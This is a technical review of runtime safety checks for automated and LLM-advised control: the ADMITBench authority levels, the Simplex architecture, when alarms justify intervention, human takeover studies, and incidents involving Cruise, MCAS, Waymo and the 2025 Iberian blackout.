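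Vyas and Mercangöz searched for a remedy by simulating single actions: starting standby pumps, changing the feed rate, venting hydrogen, emergency cooling, and changing the temperature targets at the top or bottom of the column. None kept the plant within its limits in any of the four scenarios, so their reference policy escalated the problem instead of making an unjustified change.

The plant may still have been recoverable, because the search tried only one command at a time and an agent can send three at once. Agents in the main comparison could combine commands, but most arrangements still ended in a stop in these scenarios. However, those agents had no command for escalating, and every stop was counted the same way, so an agent that recognised the problem and left the plant alone would score no better than one that missed it.

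ADMITBench turns the ADMIT gates into a common test for industrial advice from language models. Each plant has a separate profile containing its equipment, hazards, procedures and test cases. When the evidence is poor or the agent lacks authority, verifying a reading, holding the plant steady or escalating counts as a valid action. In one of the distillation cases, the agent must escalate because it has no authority to act directly.

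The benchmark has three levels of authority. At A0 the model only advises, at A1 it proposes corrections for a human to approve, and at A2 it proposes actions within fixed bounds. A model cannot raise its own level by giving reasons why the situation requires it.

ADMITBench also adds two tiers after the gates. T5 ranks the actions that have passed, and T6 records enough information for a reviewer to reconstruct the verdict. An action that has passed T0 to T4 receives the score

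0.15s₁ + 0.15s₂ + 0.20s₃ + 0.30s₄ + 0.20s₅,

where s₁ to s₅ are its marks, between 0 and 1, on tiers T1 to T5. An action that fails any gate receives no score at all. With a plain weighted average, an agent that exceeded its authority could score zero on T3 and still get 0.80 overall, which might place it above a cautious agent that stayed within its role.

The first release has only two plant profiles, a reactor and a distillation column, both written by the project's own team. All its cases are public, so a developer could tune a model to them. The verdicts also depend on the rules in the profile, so if engineers leave out a hazard, the evaluator will produce the same wrong answer every time.

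### Exact twins, stopped clocks and single runs

The acetone plant's digital twin was an exact copy of the plant, including its current faults, so the results for the twin and gate T4 show how these checks perform with perfect information. Even so, the twin did no better than no check for the three stronger models with event-driven decisions. Estimation errors would probably reduce its benefit elsewhere. In their earlier work, Vyas and colleagues also relied on a representative twin, and recommended recalibrating it during operation or simulating a range of possible values instead of one.

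The simulation pauses during each decision, so its results don't show the effect of delays, which would matter most for fast faults. The plant stops 6.9 minutes after the main reflux pump fails. In a separate test, the monitor took two minutes to confirm this fault, which leaves about 290 seconds for a decision. With the digital twin, GPT-5 nano averaged 118 seconds per decision, while Qwen3 and Mistral, running on the researchers' own hardware, averaged 336 and 405. On a running plant, Qwen3 and Mistral would probably have started the standby pump too late. Gates T0 to T3 need no simulation, so they took 28 seconds with GPT-5 nano.

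Each combination of model, check and scenario ran only once. A difference of one or two stops could easily disappear or reverse in a second run, so the table is not enough to establish whether a judge helps GPT-5 nano or whether the gates harm Qwen3. Llama's improvement with the gates is better supported because the records show how it happened.

All four models are small and far less capable than the leading models of late 2026. A stronger model may propose fewer harmful actions, leaving a validator less to catch, but it may also make subtler mistakes that pass the same rules. The study provides no evidence for either possibility.

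### The Simplex architecture

A validator can be left with no acceptable proposal. In the earlier tests by Vyas and colleagues, feedback after a rejection succeeded in only 44% of the GPT-4o-mini runs that needed correction when a pump was weakened, and in 33% when a sensor was faulty. When proposals run out in the acetone plant, the plant relies on its ordinary controllers and interlocks, but a fast-moving vehicle needs a fallback that is better prepared to take over.

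The Simplex architecture checks proposed actions using two controllers and a decision module. The advanced controller performs well, but nobody has proved it safe. The baseline controller is simple enough to verify. The decision module lets the advanced controller operate until its next command would put the machine in a state from which the baseline controller might not be able to keep it safe. Crenshaw (2008) traces the design to Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" and describes it as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

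Phan, Grosu and colleagues, in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give an example with a simulated rover steered by a neural network. The baseline controller brakes as hard as it can, at 1.6 m/s². A state is recoverable if the distance to the nearest obstacle is at least

0.21 + v²/(2 × 1.6) metres,

where v is the rover's speed, and 0.21 m covers the required clearance and a small allowance for gaps between the sensors. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the rover needs 0.41 m.

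The decision module checks every tenth of a second, and the rover can travel 0.08 m between checks. If the rover is heading straight for an obstacle 0.50 m away at top speed, the neural network may stay in control, because the rover will still have 0.42 m after the next step. At 0.45 m, another step would leave only 0.37 m, so the baseline controller takes over and stops the rover about 0.25 m from the obstacle. A check that looked only for a collision in the next step would have let the rover continue.

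The baseline controller had to take over in 456 of 10,000 runs. Phan and colleagues used these episodes to retrain the neural network while the baseline controller was in charge. In a separate test of 1,000 runs, the retrained network proposed an unrecoverable action in 8, compared with 100 before retraining.

The timing of the switch is even more important when the baseline controller can do little. Phan and colleagues also simulated an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Its strongest safety action is to turn the pump off, because it cannot remove insulin already in the body. The decision module therefore has to reject a dose before it is given if the patient's blood glucose could fall below 4 mmol/L even with the pump off afterwards.

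Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safety proof does not depend on the advanced controller, so engineers can replace or retrain it without repeating the proof. This makes the design attractive for learned components. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex as the run-time layer, because testing and verification before deployment cannot guarantee that a system will meet only situations its designers anticipated.

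The advanced controller can go only where the baseline controller can recover. If engineers can verify recovery only from a small region, the decision module will interrupt many commands that would have been safe. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, ease this restriction for mobile robots by preparing several baseline controllers and calculating during operation which regions each can recover from. Their system stayed safe in tests with injected faults.

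For many machines, nobody can write a good baseline controller that is also simple enough to verify. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove that requirement by checking each backup plan as it is made:

1. The advanced controller proposes its next command.
2. An unverified baseline controller extends that command into a full plan that ends in a safe condition, such as a stop or a holding circle.
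3. The decision module simulates the plan, allowing for every disturbance in its model.
4. If the plan is safe at every step and remains safe when its last command repeats forever, the module stores it and carries out the first command.
5. If the plan fails, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command from the last plan it stored.

The machine therefore always has a checked plan in reserve, much as a drone does under Fallback-Safe MPC. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the machine will stay within its limits if it starts with a safe plan and the decision module never accepts an unsafe one. The proof doesn't require either controller to be correct. In one simulation, neural networks steered 15 F-16s across a circle towards each other. Two collided when the networks flew them unchecked, but with the decision module all 15 stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

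This proof would also hold for a decision module that rejected every new plan and left the aircraft circling forever. Mehmood and colleagues therefore add a second result, which gives the conditions for the advanced controller to keep full control. Every command it proposes must leave a safe plan available, the baseline controller must find a safe plan whenever one exists, and the decision module must recognise that plan as safe. Real components will often fail to meet these conditions, so some unnecessary interruptions will remain.

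Simplex checks usually protect the machine but not its task. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that such checks cover collisions and road boundaries, but not whether a command leaves enough of the vehicle's budget to reach its remaining checkpoints. A detour that is safe throughout may therefore still leave the vehicle unable to reach them.

The proofs also depend on an accurate model of the machine, so weakened brakes are a problem for the rover, as they were for the car in the first section. If a fault halves the rover's braking, a decision module that still assumes full brakes may wait until an obstacle is 0.41 m away before switching to the baseline controller. The controller will then behave exactly as engineers verified, but the rover will stop 1 cm from the obstacle instead of 21 cm.

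## Deciding when to intervene, who approves and when to hand control back

The rover's decision module switches controllers when it calculates that the next command would make a safe stop impossible, which is a clear reason to intervene. An anomaly alarm is usually a much weaker reason. If nothing was wrong, intervening leaves the system worse off than doing nothing, even if the intervention was well chosen and carefully checked.

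### When an alarm justifies an intervention

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, use the standard rule of decision theory in software that advises control-room operators. It picks the action a with the highest expected utility,

EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) · P(h | evidence),

where h is a possible condition of the plant, P is its probability given the readings, and U is the value of taking action a in that condition.

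For a single alarm, the choice is between intervening and doing nothing. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C the cost of intervening, and H the harm that the intervention would avert if the danger is real. Intervening always costs C and saves H with probability p, so it pays when

pH > C.

The probability that an alarm is real, p, can be much lower than the detection rate. Suppose a plant has one real fault per 1,000 hours, and its detector catches 95% of faults but gives one false alarm per 100 hours. In 1,000 hours it produces on average 0.95 true alarms and 10 false ones, so p is 0.95/10.95, or about 8.7%. An intervention that costs $20,000 is then worthwhile only if it would avert more than about $230,000 of harm if the fault is real.

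Even if the detector caught every fault, p would rise only to 9.1%. Halving the false alarms would raise p to 16% and lower the break-even harm to about $125,000.

H includes only harm that would occur without the intervention. If an interlock would stop the plant safely anyway, a precautionary shutdown averts little more than the cost of the interlock trip. Vyas and Mercangöz assumed a charge of $20,000 for a stop. If the shutdown and the trip each cost that much, shutting down early never saves money, however reliable the alarm. Designers also have to subtract from H any harm the intervention might cause.

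### A cheap first step

Slowing down is often much cheaper than stopping. If it costs $500, it is worth doing on its own when it prevents more than about $5,800 of harm. It can also leave time to check whether the alarm is real.

Suppose that slowing the plant holds off the danger while someone makes a second check, which confirms 90% of real faults and wrongly confirms 10% of false alarms. The table compares this approach with shutting down at every alarm, over 1,000 hours.

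| Response | Shutdowns | Real faults dealt with | Cost of responding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at every alarm | 10.95 | 0.95 | $219,000 |
| Slow down, check, and shut down if confirmed | 1.86 | 0.86 | $42,600 |

If a fault would do less than about $50,000 of harm, ignoring the alarms is cheapest. Between $50,000 and about $1.9 million, slowing down to check first is best. Above that, the plant should shut down at once, because the few real faults that the check misses cost more than all the needless shutdowns.

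These figures depend on the check using different evidence from the alarm, because looking at the same faulty sensor again would confirm the mistake. They also depend on slowing down being safe and easy to undo, which is true of many pumps and robots but not of an aircraft near its stalling speed.

### Four ways to divide the decision

A person can be involved in an intervention in several ways, and the main difference between them is what happens when nobody responds.

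| Arrangement | If nobody responds | Suitable when |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Nothing changes | The fault is slow and people need to investigate anyway |
| Action after consent | Nothing changes | There are minutes to spare and the action is hard to undo |
| Action unless vetoed | The action goes ahead | Time is short and the action is easy to undo |
| Fully automatic | The action goes ahead | Waiting for a person would probably be too late |

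When the acetone plant's main reflux pump fails, an operator would typically have less than three minutes to respond to an action that GPT-5 nano had chosen using the digital twin. The software could reasonably start the standby pump unless the operator objects, because that is easy to reverse. It makes more sense to require the operator's consent before opening an emergency vent, because the released gas can't be recovered.

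If an action is both urgent and irreversible, people have to make the decision in advance. Engineers already do this when they set the trip limits of a safety instrumented system.

Operators can also use the alarm rule to work out how reliable a reviewer must be for human approval to be worth the delay. With the detector above, a reviewer who rejects 90% of false alarms saves an average of about $16,400 per alarm by preventing needless $20,000 interventions. If a real fault would do $1 million of harm, asking is worthwhile as long as the reviewer answers too late or wrongly refuses in fewer than about 19% of real cases. At $10 million, the limit falls to about 1.9%.

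### How quickly drivers take over

Some automated cars rely on the driver to take over when the car reaches its limits. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 papers on these handovers. They measure takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. They cite an earlier analysis of 520 cases that found an average of 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds.

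Some drivers take far longer than average, so a car that allows only the average time gives them too little. Many experiments allow 7 seconds, which several of the reviewed studies suggest may not be enough. Liang and colleagues used the time budgets that studies recommended to calculate that drivers took 2.65 seconds to respond and needed about 6 more seconds to act safely and comfortably. Most of those studies recommended the longest time they had tested, so 6 seconds may be too low. Even if it is enough, the total is 8.65 seconds, in which a car at 20 m/s covers 173 m, and the obstacle in the braking example was only 60 m away.

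If a takeover request comes very early, drivers may see no danger and treat it as a false alarm. A planner could instead allow for a slow driver by keeping a fallback available until the driver responds, as AESOP does while it waits for a language model.

Drivers who are already supervising the car also need time. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 real takeovers from driver-assistance systems that require constant supervision. They examined 2,031 in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. They measured safety by time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to meet if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of these cases, the minimum time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. Among drivers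 who braked, the average time to collision was shortest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

This does not prove that the takeovers made matters worse, because the gaps were already shrinking and there is no record of what the software would have done if it had stayed in control. But it is a good reason to keep collision protection running after the handover, as Wang and Zhou recommend.

### Control-room operators with AI advice

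Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, on a simulated formaldehyde plant. They divided them into four groups, each with one more kind of support than the last:

- unsorted alarms and paper procedures;
- alarms sorted by priority;
- procedures on the screen;
- AI advice, which detected the fault early and gave a shortened procedure for the current situation.

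In two fairly simple faults, the group with AI advice reacted faster, recovered the plant faster and had fewer alarms than the group with on-screen procedures alone. The third fault produced a flood of alarms, and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes. The advice made no significant difference to the error rate in this fault (p = 0.176). Sorting the alarms by priority reduced errors (p = 0.034), but this is weak evidence because the researchers compared so many measures.

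The researchers' observations may help explain the limited benefit. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, report that many participants followed the ordinary on-screen procedure instead of the AI advice, and that some used the advice only when they were running out of time. When the two seemed to conflict, participants stopped using the AI. Several did not notice its suggestions immediately. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close an on-screen window, because both buttons were blue.

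Abbas and colleagues compared 47 people from the same research project, some with AI advice and some without. Those with advice acted faster and reported a lower workload, but were about as successful at recovering the plant. They also scored lower on situational awareness, meaning their grasp of what the plant was doing. The paper's abstract describes an increase in awareness, but its comparison of the groups shows a decrease. A decrease would matter for any arrangement that relies on the operator's consent, because an operator who has lost track of the plant is less able to recognise a bad proposal.

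### Accepting wrong advice

*Transparent systems, opaque results* describes experiments in which people received automated advice on how to avoid a collision. In one experiment, participants followed the advice 75.3% of the time when it was right and 56.6% of the time when it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad only to some extent.

If a model makes 100 proposals, 90 of them right, a reviewer with these acceptance and refusal rates will refuse about 4 of the 10 wrong proposals and about 22 of the 90 right ones. The approval step is then worthwhile only if carrying out a wrong action does at least about five times as much harm as failing to carry out a right one. These rates come from one task and would change with the reviewer's skill and the model's record, but a designer can make the same calculation for any reviewer whose rates are known.

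Making the aid more transparent did not stop participants from following wrong advice. Those with the transparent version followed it 60.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelling data with AI suggestions were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. An approval screen with one button for "accept" and a long form for "reject" would therefore encourage people to accept bad proposals.

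Trained operators may do better. In the studies covered by *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), automation bias was much weaker or absent when experts worked on tasks like those in their own jobs. Many of the studies that found this bias used paid online workers with no stake in the result. Students in a simulator probably fall between these two groups, so a plant's owner would need to test its own operators with the actual software. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes research that recommends testing people and software together, including when the software performs badly.

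### Auto GCAS and the case for acting without a person

An unconscious pilot can't approve a recovery, so Auto GCAS, the system that saved the student pilot in the first section, acts by itself. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounted for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. It starts a 5 g pull-up only if a collision is imminent, and the pilot can override it.

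Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved, probably as of an earlier date. Although both organisations helped develop the system, these saves happened in real flight, which makes them far stronger evidence than most learned recovery methods have.

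Auto GCAS uses no learned model. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration of how to bring the system to small civil aircraft, describes its behaviour as deterministic and bound by clear rules. The system's success supports automatic action in an emergency with one well-understood remedy, but it is not evidence that a learned model can choose the remedy.

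Small civil aircraft still fly into the ground even with terrain warnings. LeClair and colleagues note that pilots often ignore or switch off systems that give too many false alarms. Auto GCAS keeps false alarms down by waiting until almost the last moment, and the alarm rule explains why this works. A few seconds earlier, p would be much lower because many pilots would be about to turn away by themselves. At the last moment, p is close to 1, and intervening interrupts the pilot only briefly while averting the loss of the aircraft and everyone in it.

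Waiting also leaves less room for error, and the system can endanger a safe aircraft. LeClair and colleagues measure the overall effect with a risk ratio, the risk of collision with the system divided by the risk without it. Suppose 100 aircraft would crash without the system. With it, 10 still crash in ways it wasn't designed to prevent, 5 crash despite its attempts to save them, and 1 crashes because of it. That makes 16 crashes instead of 100, a ratio of 0.16.

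The study proposes that the system should wrongly create a collision risk no more than once in 100,000 flight hours in cruise and once in 10,000 near airports, and should activate needlessly in cruise no more than once in 1,000 hours. The experimental civil version flew for only 61.3 hours, far too few to check any of these rates, and the study also recommends large numbers of simulated flights.

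The study also argues that the system should not take over if a pilot would have succeeded more often. But its formal requirement is weaker, because the system's chance of avoiding the ground only has to be greater than an average pilot's chance of crashing. If the pilot would crash 10% of the time, a system that succeeded half the time would pass, even though the pilot would have succeeded 90% of the time. A better requirement would compare the two chances of success.

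A pilot's power to override the system is useful only if the pilot can tell that the system is wrong. LeClair and colleagues expect that pilots are likely to be able to tell in daylight and clear weather. In cloud, the pilot must first check other instruments while the aircraft is already manoeuvring.

An automatic system can also do much more than a single pull-up. AIAA's *Autoland System Completes First Emergency Landing of a Civil Aircraft* (2026) reports that an emergency landing system activated itself and landed an aircraft in Colorado after the pilots reported a loss of cabin pressure.

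### When to leave the fallback

A fallback should end only when the system would stay safe under its normal controller. Normal readings are not enough to show this, because the fallback may be the only reason they are normal. For example, if a reactor's hydrogen vent is partly blocked and the fallback has cut the feed, the pressure will appear normal until someone restores the feed.

In the original Simplex architecture, the baseline controller kept control until someone re-enabled the advanced one by hand. Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex Architecture adds reverse switching, which automatically returns control to the advanced controller under a stricter condition than the one for taking it away.

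The rover shows why the two conditions must differ. Suppose the baseline controller has stopped it 0.25 m from an obstacle. A stationary rover needs only 0.21 m, so with a single threshold the neural network would get control back immediately. If the network accelerated towards the obstacle again, carrying out its second command would leave the rover too little room to stop, so the baseline controller would take over after a tenth of a second. This switching could repeat indefinitely. In a chemical plant, it would wear out valves and could upset the process more than the original fault.

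Phan and colleagues prevent this by returning control only when every obstacle is at least

5 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.41 = 0.81 m

away. That is the rover's full stopping allowance of 0.41 m plus the distance it covers in five steps at top speed. The network then cannot trigger another switch for at least four steps. Engineers call this use of separate entry and exit thresholds hysteresis. An industrial plant can use it too, for example by starting a fallback when an anomaly score exceeds 5 and ending it only after the score has stayed below 3 for ten minutes.

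A rover that stayed where it had stopped would never meet the exit condition, so the baseline controller turns it in a random safe direction and drives it until it meets the condition. Wide margins can also keep a machine under its fallback controller. The rover is 0.2 m across, so it cannot be 0.81 m from both walls of a corridor narrower than about 1.8 m. The neural network may drive into such a corridor, but if the baseline controller takes over there, it will keep control until the rover leaves.

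For the artificial pancreas, Phan and colleagues instead simulate the neural network's next ten steps and return control to it if it would not need to be stopped during them. This avoids setting an arbitrary distance and tests the normal controller directly, but it requires an accurate model. Both designs keep their safety guarantee even if the exit condition is poorly chosen, because they still check each new command.

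The network may still make the same mistake later, so the architecture retrains it. In 10,000 simulated runs of the artificial pancreas, the baseline controller had to take over in 250 of the first 400 and in none of the rest. The researchers had deliberately undertrained the network, so it had plenty of room to improve. Retraining also wouldn't fix physical faults such as a blocked vent or a worn brake.

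Even a single switch can be too abrupt for some machines. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) gives the example of pacemakers, which are sensitive to very small changes in control. It replaces the switch with a weighted mixture of the two controllers' commands,

u = w₁·u₁ + w₂·u₂,

where u₁ comes from the advanced controller and u₂ from the baseline controller. Changing the weights gradually makes the transition smoother, but a mixture of two safe commands may not be safe. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average goes straight into it. A mixture therefore needs its own safety check. Switching can also make a machine unstable even when each controller is stable by itself, and *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) treats stability as a design requirement alongside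 safety.

When control returns to a person, the exit condition also has to cover whether that person is ready. LeClair and colleagues list three options for the end of an Auto GCAS manoeuvre: the autopilot stays on until the pilot disconnects it, it disconnects and returns control to the pilot, or it returns to its previous state. If the pilot was flying by hand and has passed out, only the first option keeps the aircraft under control, and a pilot who is awake can still disconnect the autopilot quickly.

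## How automated interventions have caused harm

Auto GCAS has saved lives in real flight, but other automatic interventions have injured or killed people, or made an emergency worse. Only some of them involved learned models. Robotaxis use learned models to recognise and predict what is around them, while the aircraft and power-grid equipment described below followed fixed rules. The rule-based cases still matter for learned recovery because a learned model in their place would rely on the same sensors and, with the same authority, could do the same damage.

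### A robotaxi that pulled over with a pedestrian underneath

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The driverless car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to get out of traffic. Cruise, which operated the car, published an investigation that includes a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent (Cruise, 2024).

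| Time from contact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.25 s | The car starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 s | It hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and its software classifies this as a side impact |
| 1.78 s | It stops |
| 1.83 s | It sets off again to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 s | Software detects a mismatch in wheel rotation and orders an immediate stop |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest |

The first impact was probably unavoidable. To miss her, the car would have had to start braking 0.78 seconds before contact, about when she landed in its lane. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, but would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

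The car drove on because its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The software located impacts using its record of nearby objects from the moment before. At that moment, the lidar sensors (which measure distance with laser light) could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software placed her at the side of the car. Its response to a side impact was to pull over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map showed the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software did not classify the position as a stopping place.

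Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so a monitor that checked only the health of the components would not have helped. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never tracked them after the impact. A crude check on the wheels ended the manoeuvre when one rear wheel turned by a different amount from the others, about four seconds after the car set off again.

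Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the updated version would have kept the car stationary. An earlier version of the filing, Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), estimated that the old software could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The fleet had driven just over five million miles. The chance of at least one such collision in that distance is about 39% at the higher rate and about 5% at the lower rate, so the crash suggests that the true rate was nearer the higher end.

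Cruise's cars used a deep neural network to predict how other road users would move, but it did not predict that the pedestrian would end up in the car's lane. The collision response system assigned a severity to each impact, based partly on the type of object and the location, and each severity had a prescribed manoeuvre. Cruise redacted most of the details, so it is unclear whether any of the collision response was learned.

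A better classifier might have identified the impact correctly, but the design would still have been fragile because a single classification was enough to move the car out of a stop. Moving could kill someone, whereas staying put would have blocked a lane, so a car should move after a collision only if it has positive evidence that nobody is underneath. A learned recovery policy needs the same condition.

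### MCAS and one faulty sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX's engines are larger and mounted further forward than those of earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handles when its nose is high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS. If a sensor showed too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

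In October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesian investigators found that a repair shop had miscalibrated it. In response to the false readings, MCAS, the aircraft's automated flight-control software, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The pilots raised it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A false sensor reading also set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 157 people died.

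MCAS also had more authority than it needed. Boeing's original design let it move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees, but the final version could move it by 2.5 degrees. The system could then act again five seconds after the pilots stopped correcting it. A limit on each action gives little protection when the system can keep repeating the action. This also applies to a language-model agent that may change a plant's target only slightly each time but can do so every five minutes.

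The pilots could stop MCAS by cutting power to the stabiliser's motor. A Lion Air crew had done this on the same aircraft the day before it crashed, and landed safely. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and its safety analysis assumed that crews would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. The Ethiopian crew did cut the power, but they could not turn the stabiliser back by hand at high speed. They appear to have switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

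Boeing changed the software so that MCAS compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree by more than a set amount. It now acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column.

Requiring two sensors to agree makes a system more likely to fail to act when it should. If each sensor has a 1% chance of falsely reporting danger and a 1% chance of missing a real one, and the sensors fail independently, requiring agreement cuts the chance of a false alarm to 0.01% but raises the chance of a miss to about 2%.

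| Rule for acting | Acts when there is no danger | Fails to act in real danger |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Three sensors, any two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The second rule suits MCAS because pilots can fly the aircraft safely without it. A reactor's emergency cooling has to work when needed, so the third rule suits it better. The figures for both rules get worse if one cause, such as ice, affects several sensors at once.

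MCAS did not use a learned model. A model of normal behaviour trained on both sensors would probably have detected the 21-degree difference between their readings, but simple subtraction would have detected it too. A learned recovery policy that received only the faulty reading could have made the same mistake as MCAS.

### Robotaxis waiting for help in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go, and then wait for a reply. This is a sensible fallback for one car at one junction.

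Waymo (2026), in a filing to California's utilities regulator, reported that requests rose far above their usual number at about 5 p.m. Some cars stood at junctions with dark signals and added to the congestion. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 Waymo cars operating in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. Some of these stops had other causes, such as traffic jams. The driving software handled most junctions, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

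The harm fell mainly on people outside the cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. SFCTA also counts more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is probably the number of stops, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area. A safety measure based on the cars' own collisions would not have included any of these incidents.

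Cars that share a pool of remote workers can quickly run out of help. In a hypothetical fleet of 800 cars, each car asks for help after 20 minutes of driving, and each request takes a worker 30 seconds. Twenty workers can answer 40 requests a minute, which is just enough. If a power cut makes each car ask after 10 minutes instead, the queue grows until half the fleet is stopped and each car waits 10 minutes for every 10 minutes it drives. SFCTA reports that Waymo declined to disclose how many remote workers it has for each car.

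Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. That is mostly right, but the cars were also designed to wait for an answer. Waymo now has an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals, and can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask for help less often.

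Waymo's cars rely heavily on learned models, but in this incident too few people were available to answer the cars' requests. Learned recovery can be overloaded in the same way when many machines share one slow model. AESOP's guarantee, for instance, depends on response times measured in ordinary conditions. If a storm made a thousand drones query the same server at once, many answers could arrive too late for the guarantee to hold.

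### Generators that disconnected to protect themselves

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes it as the first blackout in Europe in which the voltage rose too high.

High voltage can damage a generator, so protective equipment disconnects it when the voltage exceeds a set limit. But many generators also hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. When one of them disconnects, it stops absorbing reactive power, and the power lines carry less power. Both effects raise the voltage, which brings other generators closer to their limits.

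The first major disconnection, of 355 megawatts (MW) in Granada, came at 12:32:57. Another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW in several provinces one second later. By 12:33:21, the remaining alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports a total loss of 25,638 MW in Spain. The first three disconnections, about 2,000 MW together, made up only 8% of that total.

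The voltages allowed in normal operation were very close to those at which generators could disconnect. According to Power Magazine, Spanish rules let the 400-kilovolt (kV) grid reach 435 kV for short periods, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some were set to disconnect at even lower voltages. Digital Substation reports that at least ten disconnections broke the applicable requirements.

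One badly set generator can start a cascade. Suppose five generators are set to disconnect at 435, 437, 439, 441 and 443 kV, and each disconnection raises the voltage by 3 kV. A disturbance that lifts the voltage to 435 kV disconnects the first generator, which raises the voltage to 438 kV. That disconnects the second and raises the voltage to 441 kV, and the other three then disconnect as well. If the first generator's limit had been 440 kV, none of them would have disconnected.

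Other interventions had used up some of the margin earlier that day. The operators' measures against oscillations in the grid worked, but they also raised the voltage, which stayed within the permitted range. Because the voltage was low during the oscillations, the operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power. Shunt reactors in Spain are switched by hand, and when the voltage shot up, there was no time to connect those that were still disconnected. An intervention can correct one quantity and push another towards its limit, as the agent did when it emptied the leaking drum faster.

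As a last defence, automatic equipment cuts off some customers when demand exceeds supply and the grid's frequency falls, to restore the balance. This equipment worked in both countries but could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. Cutting off customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

The panel recommends that generators help control voltage actively, that their owners correct protection settings, and that grid operators update automatic defences to handle fast voltage changes. None of the protection it describes used learned models.

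When machines share a road, a grid or a supply of cooling water, a protective action by one can trigger protective actions by others. Let r be the average number of further actions that each action directly triggers. If r is below 1, a single action leads to about 1/(1 − r) actions in total, including itself, which is 2 when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the cascade can continue until there are no machines left to trigger. No test on a single machine can measure r. Running the same learned recovery policy on many machines may increase r, because the copies tend to respond to the same conditions in the same way at the same time.

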